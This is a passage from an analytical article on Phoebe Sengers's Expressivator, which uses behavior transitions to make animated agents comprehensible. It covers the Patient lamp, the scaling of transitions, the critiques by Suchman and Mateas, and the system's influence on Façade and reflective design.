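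| Whirls around to face the Overseer and exercises frantically | It is obeying out of fear |
| Slows down as the Overseer leaves | It was making the effort because the Overseer was there |

Viewers can interpret the first calm glance as inattention only because they have already seen that the Overseer terrifies the Patient. At the start of the story, the same glance might have suggested that the Patient was not afraid.

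The code works differently from the story. In the thesis's outline of this transition, the program first deletes the reading behavior and only then makes the lamp look at the Overseer. When the Patient seems to go back to its reading, the program is therefore already set to exercise, and the slow realization is a performance for the audience. The transition then starts the exercise behavior at high energy, adds a part that makes the lamp watch the Overseer, and reduces the energy as the Overseer goes away.

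The thesis's second example comes from the end of the story. The Patient is banging its head on the ground to repair a short circuit when the Overseer lowers a "Death Ray Machine" over it. Without a transition, the lamp just cowers and trembles, as it has for much of the story, and one viewer thought the machine was taking an X-ray. With the transition, the Patient's light comes back on. It looks slowly up at the machine, turns trembling to the viewer, does both again, and keeps looking at the viewer until it dies. Sengers reports that people who saw this version understood the scene better and felt far more pity. She does not say how many people watched or how she compared their reactions.

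### The number of transitions

Sengers considered the number of transitions the greatest conceptual problem with the Expressivator, because a designer might need one for every possible change of behavior. The Patient has eight high-level signifiers, so there are 56 possible changes between them, counting reading to exercising and exercising to reading as two. Sengers needed only 15 transitions for these, and 25 more for the 16 low-level signifiers.

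Comparing 15 with 56 overstates the saving, because some transitions are generic and cover several pairs. For example, the transition in which the Overseer knocks the Patient out can start from any behavior. Many other pairs made no sense and needed no transition.

Having two levels also reduces the number of transitions, because low-level signifiers need them only within the same high-level signifier. A single group of 100 low-level signifiers would have 9,900 ordered pairs. Ten groups of ten would have 900 ordered pairs within the groups, plus 90 ordered pairs of groups. The total of 990 is a tenth as many, but still a lot of transitions to write by hand.

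The Patient is too small to show how the work would grow. Sengers designed, but did not build, a fuller version with 27 high-level transitions, nearly twice as many as the Patient has. The Patient also does not clearly meet Rodney Brooks's challenge of integrating more than a dozen behaviors, since it passes that number only if the low-level signifiers count.

### What viewers understood

Sengers admits the animation was weak, and viewers sometimes misread the Patient's simple movements. Hap sends the body commands such as "jump", and a separate motor system decides how and when to carry them out. This helps an agent cope with unpredictable surroundings but makes precise timing impossible. With an animation editor, Sengers made a good-looking headbanging sequence in about five minutes. Programming the same behavior in Hap took days, and the lamp often looked as if it were nodding or having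 a seizure. The whole method depends on such details because a transition can't explain anything to viewers who don't recognize its gestures.

The evidence that the Expressivator makes agents easier to understand consists of Sengers's analysis of examples and her informal impressions of viewers' reactions. In the thesis acknowledgements, she thanks the computer scientist James Lester for helping to design a user study that "unfortunately never came into being". She proposed showing people the system either with or without transitions, and recording them as they said what they thought the agent was doing and why. Researchers would then compare their comments with what the designer had intended.

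Sengers also questions whether statistical tests suit this kind of work. An agent that deeply affects a few people might satisfy its designer more than one that slightly affects many, just as sales are a poor measure of a novel. That is a reasonable way to judge the Industrial Graveyard as art, but Sengers also makes a general claim about how people understand agents, and that claim needs evidence from people who did not build the system.

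In Sengers's proposed study, the version with transitions would have shown more gestures and given viewers more time, and either might have helped even if the gestures explained nothing. A third version, with equally long transitions that only blended the behaviors, would have separated these effects. Sengers had already built such transitions.

Sengers thinks the approach could also work for semi-autonomous remotely operated robots, online avatars and teaching agents. She doubts that it would suit automatic theorem provers, because the Expressivator relies on visible, concrete action and theorem provers reason abstractly. She does not discuss a different difficulty with robots, which is that they sometimes need to act before explaining why. The Patient can look at the clock before it obeys, but a robot about to hit something should stop immediately.

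## Agents as communication, and how readers responded

Sengers presents the Expressivator as one product of *socially situated AI*, her general method of treating an agent's makers, audience and culture as part of its environment.

### The missing part of the environment

Researchers in alternative AI already held that intelligence depends on an agent's surroundings, so it makes no sense to judge an agent apart from them. Sengers argues that in practice they counted only the physical surroundings, and that those who studied social environments usually meant other agents. They left out the metaphors researchers think with, the funding and prestige that favor some kinds of agent, and the expectations people bring to anything that seems to act on purpose.

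Some researchers deliberately left out intention and purpose. Sengers quotes Tim Smithers, who wrote in 1992 that the word "agent" carries notions of intentionality and purposefulness "that we wish to avoid". She replies that these notions don't go away when researchers ignore them. She compares the omission to Taylorism, in which experts studied workers together with their equipment, and to hospital psychiatry, in which staff watch how a patient treats other people. In all these cases, the experts study their subject's surroundings but leave themselves out. Sengers doesn't accuse AI researchers of hiding anything. Scientists and engineers learn to simplify a problem by separating it from its background, and most have no training in studying that background.

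Her technical reason for including the designer is that code can depend on the designer's cultural ideas even when no symbol in it names them. Critics of classical AI had pointed out that a programmer who manipulates tokens called "thoughts" may come to believe that the program thinks. Alternative researchers used few such tokens, and some believed that this also rid their work of cultural assumptions. Sengers imagines a walking robot that turns a camera image into one of two control signals, one for a gait suited to carpet and one for a gait suited to other floors. The code may contain no variable named "on-carpet", but the engineer had to think about carpets to write it. Similarly, a designer who gives a dog the behaviors "beg" and "play fetch" relies on cultural ideas about what dogs do.

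The argument is convincing for behaviors, because agents jump exactly where the designer's categories end. It is less convincing for funding and prestige, because Sengers doesn't show how either affected Silas or the Woggles, and no mechanism in the Expressivator deals with them.

### From autonomy to communication

Sengers states the method as three postulates.

1. People can evaluate an agent only in relation to its environment, which includes its creators and observers as well as the objects around it.
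2. Designers should concentrate on how the agent interacts with its physical and social environments, and should explicitly consider the goals of everyone who makes, uses or judges it.
3. An agent is a representation. Its makers are depicting life as their culture understands it, and are not creating life.

In everyday work, the postulates change the metaphor for an agent. Many researchers treated autonomy as an agent's defining feature. Sengers quotes Lenny Foner, who wrote that without some independence from its user an agent is "just a glorified front-end". Sengers proposes thinking of the agent as a message. The designer of an artificial cat has ideas about what the cat wants and why it does things, and viewers should be able to pick these up from watching it.

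She credits earlier work on believable characters, including Loyall's and Neal Reilly's, with moving in this direction. She also thinks the metaphor is useful outside art, wherever people need to understand an agent's purpose or limitations.

The two metaphors are less opposed than Sengers suggests. Foner meant that an agent should be able to start useful work without waiting for a command, and a designer can allow that while still planning how the agent will appear to people. She takes him to imply that an agent is fundamentally a "thing-for-itself", which is a much stronger claim. The third postulate also fits a cartoon lamp better than a delivery robot, whose job involves more than representation.

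### Critical technical practice

Sengers calls her work an example of *critical technical practice*. Philip Agre, one of the builders of Pengi, used this term for technical work in which researchers continually examine and revise their own assumptions. He wanted AI researchers to study their own field as part of their ordinary work, even though this "places all of its concepts and methods at risk" (quoted in Mateas, 2004, *Michael Mateas responds*).

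In Agre's version, the researcher starts with a technical problem, treats it as a philosophical one, and uses what that reveals to find a technical solution. Sengers likewise started with the problem of incomprehensible agents, used the critics of psychiatry to understand it, and developed the Expressivator as a solution.

### Suchman's response

*First Person* printed Sengers's essay with responses by Mateas and by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people use machines. In *Lucy Suchman responds (excerpt)*, Suchman (2004) found the critique and the system poorly connected. She had been following the account of schizophrenia with growing interest when she felt thrown, "like Alice through the looking-glass", into a world of agent-building with its own characters and problems. Trying to connect the two made her feel like the psychiatrist facing the patient. She wondered whether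 Sengers might present the work as a new kind of communicative computer animation instead of as the design of an agent.

Suchman also distinguished a narrative designed to be understood from the understanding that people produce together. In ordinary life, she pointed out, no invisible hand fixes our intentions or checks whether we have communicated them properly, and no one can definitively track what has come across. She concluded, "Life is only metaphorically a story." Her point about tracking is a direct objection to the Expressivator's record of what the audience has probably seen.

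Sengers (2004), in *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn*, agreed that life is not a story, and added that the Patient is therefore not alive. People may still tell stories about life, she argued, as long as the audience can trace each story to a teller who is accountable for it. For this reason, she had made the Patient an obvious cartoon. Its story was her own, she said, citing "Madness and Automation". But she conceded that her "prepackaged narrative" leaves the audience little room for interpretation.

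Sengers offered *Petit Mal*, a robot by the artist Simon Penny, as a contrast. It navigates in simple ways and avoids obstacles, but onlookers regularly read much more into it. Penny wanted to find out how far people would attribute meaning to a robot, so he left them free to interpret it in many ways. Sengers thought this made *Petit Mal* livelier than the Patient, but she doubted that anyone could make its behavior much more complex without greatly narrowing the possible interpretations. She suggested working toward something between the two approaches.

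*Petit Mal* doesn't fully answer Suchman either. Its onlookers have more freedom than the Patient's, but they do all the interpreting themselves, whereas Suchman described an understanding that both sides contribute to.

Sengers attributed the poor fit to tension between disciplines. She took Suchman's advice to mean that critics should examine agent-building from outside and perhaps break with it completely. She replied that some critics have to enter the field and relate their analysis to its problems, because otherwise its members can't be expected to listen. The drawback is that no single perspective covers the whole work, so readers have to make an effort.

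This is a good defense of writing for engineers, but Suchman asks for less in her published excerpt. Sengers could have built the Patient in the same way and called it an animation, though that would have weakened her claim to be correcting AI.

### Mateas's response

Mateas, whose similar method combines AI research with art, replied in *Expressive AI* (Mateas 2001). He described an AI system as "both a messenger for and a message from the author". One of his examples was *Office Plant #1*, a robotic plant he made with the roboticist Marc Boehlen. It sorts its owner's incoming email into social and emotional categories and responds with slow movements and quiet sounds. Mateas wanted it to be a slightly mysterious presence in the office, but technical researchers tended to take it for a device that shows people whether to read their mail.

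Mateas agreed with Sengers that an AI system is a representation, but asked why her method covers only agents. Another of his works, *Terminal Time*, makes biased historical documentaries based on how loudly a cinema audience applauds different answers to its questions. It uses symbolic AI and communicates with an audience, but calling it an agent would make the word meaningless. An artist who thinks only about agents may miss such possibilities. Mateas asked what would change if Sengers replaced "agent" with "AI system" in her postulates.

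Sengers answered that the postulates would hold for any computational system. Applied that broadly, they would state what researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, had "known all along". She had started with agents because their builders think of them as existing independently of creators and audience, which makes them an extreme case. Her answer makes the postulates easier to accept but less original. Only their application to machines that researchers had considered exempt remains new.

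She then gave three more general postulates, which had proved useful in her later work on avatars and on appliances that make people aware of their environment. The first is that designers need to evaluate a system in relation to the society and culture around it, as well as technically. The second is that systems contain culturally specific assumptions, which affect how they behave and what their users experience. The third is that responsible designers should therefore choose those assumptions carefully. This adds an ethical responsibility to the method. Under the original three postulates, designers had to consider everyone's goals but were not responsible for the assumptions they built in. The new postulates also leave out the idea of the agent as a message.

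Mateas also argued that a critical technical practice needs three disciplines. Critical theory exposes hidden assumptions, but its tools are mostly for negation, so a third field has to help the technical one produce something positive. That field is art in his own work and, he thought, narrative psychology in Sengers's. Sengers replied that hers would be "a very wobbly practice" on three legs, because the narrative psychology leg was so much shorter than the others, and she considered it part of her cultural theory anyway. She required only a technical practice and one other with a critical perspective.

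Sengers and Mateas disagree partly about how to count. Sengers admitted that criticism would probably struggle without another discipline to supply a concrete alternative. Her project supports Mateas's view, since she needed Bruner's list of narrative properties to decide what to program.

Sengers also dropped Agre's requirement that the technical problem come first. In Expressive AI, the artist starts with something to communicate and chooses technical problems accordingly. She saw no reason to exclude such work if it makes sense both technically and critically.

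### The essay in *First Person*

The editors of *First Person* put the essay in a section called "Critical Simulation", with essays by Penny and the game designer Gonzalo Frasca. One of the editors, Wardrip-Fruin (2004), wrote in *Critical Simulation @ ebr* that the section foregrounds ethical and political concerns. In the section's introduction, *Critical Simulation*, Harrigan (2004) observed that only Sengers explicitly calls her work a critical technical practice. Harrigan also suggested that scholars of film and literature may look for stories in simulations too readily, while computer scientists may not look for them enough.

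In *Ian Bogost's response to Critical Simulation*, the game designer Bogost (2004) connected socially situated AI with his own idea of a "simulation gap" between a system's rules and the player's subjective experience, which players have to work through for themselves. The postulates are similar in that they define an agent partly by its audience. But Sengers wrote transitions to close the kind of gap that Bogost designed his games to open.

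In her review of the book *First Person* for *Leonardo*, Maia Engeli discussed several contributions she found particularly substantial, and Sengers's essay was not among them.

### *Façade*

The Expressivator directly influenced *Façade*, an interactive drama by Mateas and Andrew Stern. The player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is in serious trouble, and talks to them by typing. In *A Behavior Language for Story-based Believable Agents*, Mateas and Stern (2002) described ABL, the extension of Hap they developed for the characters. One of its additions lets behaviors inspect, stop, suspend or change other active behaviors.

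In an email that Wardrip-Fruin published in *Façade, Petz, and The Expressivator* (2007), Mateas wrote that Sengers's metalevel controls had directly influenced this part of ABL. She had added her controls ad hoc, and he and Stern wanted to build them into the language.

Trip's greeting at the door is an example of how they applied it. He has to greet the player, call Grace and invite the player in. Meanwhile, behaviors called handlers wait for things the player might do, such as mentioning Grace.

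- If Trip is already calling Grace, he ignores the remark.
- If he has not called her yet, the handler interrupts him. He says "Oh, yeah", calls her at once, and does not repeat the call later.
- If he has already called her, he says that she's coming.

The full greeting has about fifty handlers. Sengers had used metalevel controls mainly to show why a character changes its own activity. Mateas and Stern also used them to let the player interrupt a scene without losing track of it.

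Wardrip-Fruin asked whether *Façade* avoided what Sengers calls schizophrenia. Stern was unsure, because players can still make Grace and Trip change the subject quite often. Mateas answered that these changes don't count as schizophrenia, since the player knows why they happened, but that jumping back to the earlier topic without a transition would. His answer makes Sengers's definition more precise, because it allows an agent to switch any number of times if the observer can see why.

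Neither Stern nor Mateas thought that a designer needs critical theory to find the solution. Stern had written small transitions for *Petz*, a series of virtual pets, in the 1990s. After eating, a pet might look around for something to do, or look to the player for reassurance, before it started to play. He added these transitions because they seemed obviously necessary when he tested the program. Mateas found Sengers's criticism of AI interesting in its own right, but called this problem "bread-and-butter to designers and artists". The success of transitions is therefore poor evidence for the comparison with psychiatry, since Stern arrived at much the same technique without it.

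### *Expressive Processing*

Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.4*, a draft section of his book *Expressive Processing*, treated the Expressivator as a step from the Woggles toward *Façade*. He accepted Sengers's diagnosis and compared agents with actors, whose job is to do what will communicate, even if it isn't the correct thing. He also contrasted the Woggles with the characters in *The Sims*, a game about simulated households. Players can understand these characters' sudden changes of behavior. For example, a dash to the bathroom makes sense because players can see a meter for each character's bladder. Sengers wanted viewers to get this kind of information from the behavior itself.

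Wardrip-Fruin called the Expressivator "an interesting middle path" between scripted animation and autonomous characters. But he thought it lacked a drama manager, which was the reason the Oz Project had wanted flexible characters. The project had planned for this program to direct the characters from offstage and keep the story moving. Without one, the Expressivator does not show whether characters can explain themselves while also taking direction.

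He also retold a story from Joseph Bates about a Woggle called Shrimp, which occasionally hit its head on the ground because of a programming error. Viewers invented psychological explanations, which were always wrong, and found Shrimp more interesting and alive. The story is awkward for Sengers because misunderstanding an agent can evidently make it seem more lifelike. Wardrip-Fruin argued that such accidents work only when the rest of the behavior seems ordinary and appropriate, and that a whole system of them would have been "a dismal failure". His argument is plausible, but it means that making an agent seem alive and making it comprehensible are separate goals, which Sengers tends to treat as one.

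In the comments on the draft, a reader named Mark distinguished Sengers's criticism that designers fragment agents from her criticism that they treat agents as independent beings rather than as communication. He thought the second had influenced *Façade* more, because its creators direct most of the action and leave only small details to the characters. Wardrip-Fruin agreed that the two criticisms were different. Mark doubted that Sengers would, since she thinks researchers misunderstand people as well as programs when they study individuals in isolation. But designers can accept the second criticism without accepting her account of fragmentation or taking a view on schizophrenia.

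### Reflective design

Sengers's own later work was mostly in HCI. In *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (2015), Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers explain why critical technical practice found more followers there than in AI. AI researchers had eagerly adopted the technical ideas in the 1987 paper that introduced Pengi, but ignored Agre's criticism of their field. In HCI, a community came to combine design with criticism. Sengers and others contributed *reflective design*, which extends Agre's idea of critical technical practice. Sengers had used criticism in building the Expressivator to get past one technical obstacle, but in reflective design it is part of every stage of designing and using a technology.

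*Affector*, which Sengers made with Simeon Warner and Kirsten Boehner, shows how far she had moved from prepackaged narrative. It is a video link between two friends' offices that alters the picture according to sensor readings. The system doesn't identify anyone's emotions, so the friends interpret the altered picture themselves. The makers also used and evaluated the system, and they changed it in response to their own experience. *Affector* is closer to *Petit Mal* than to the Patient in this respect. It is also closer to what Suchman had described, because two people can work out the meaning between them.

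Khovanskaya and her coauthors, who include Sengers, also qualify Sengers's earlier defense of working inside a field. In 2004 she had described the drawback mainly as extra effort for the reader, and they add that the field may keep a technique and discard the criticism that came with it. Agre had warned that a new method needs other methods around it, and that the existing ones may pull it back toward tradition. Something similar happened to "cultural probes", a technique that William Gaver developed to learn about people's lives without claiming to be objective. Other researchers soon "improved" it into a more conventional way of collecting data. Khovanskaya and her coauthors think the danger is smaller in HCI than it was in AI, because HCI reviewers are more likely to know the critical tradition.
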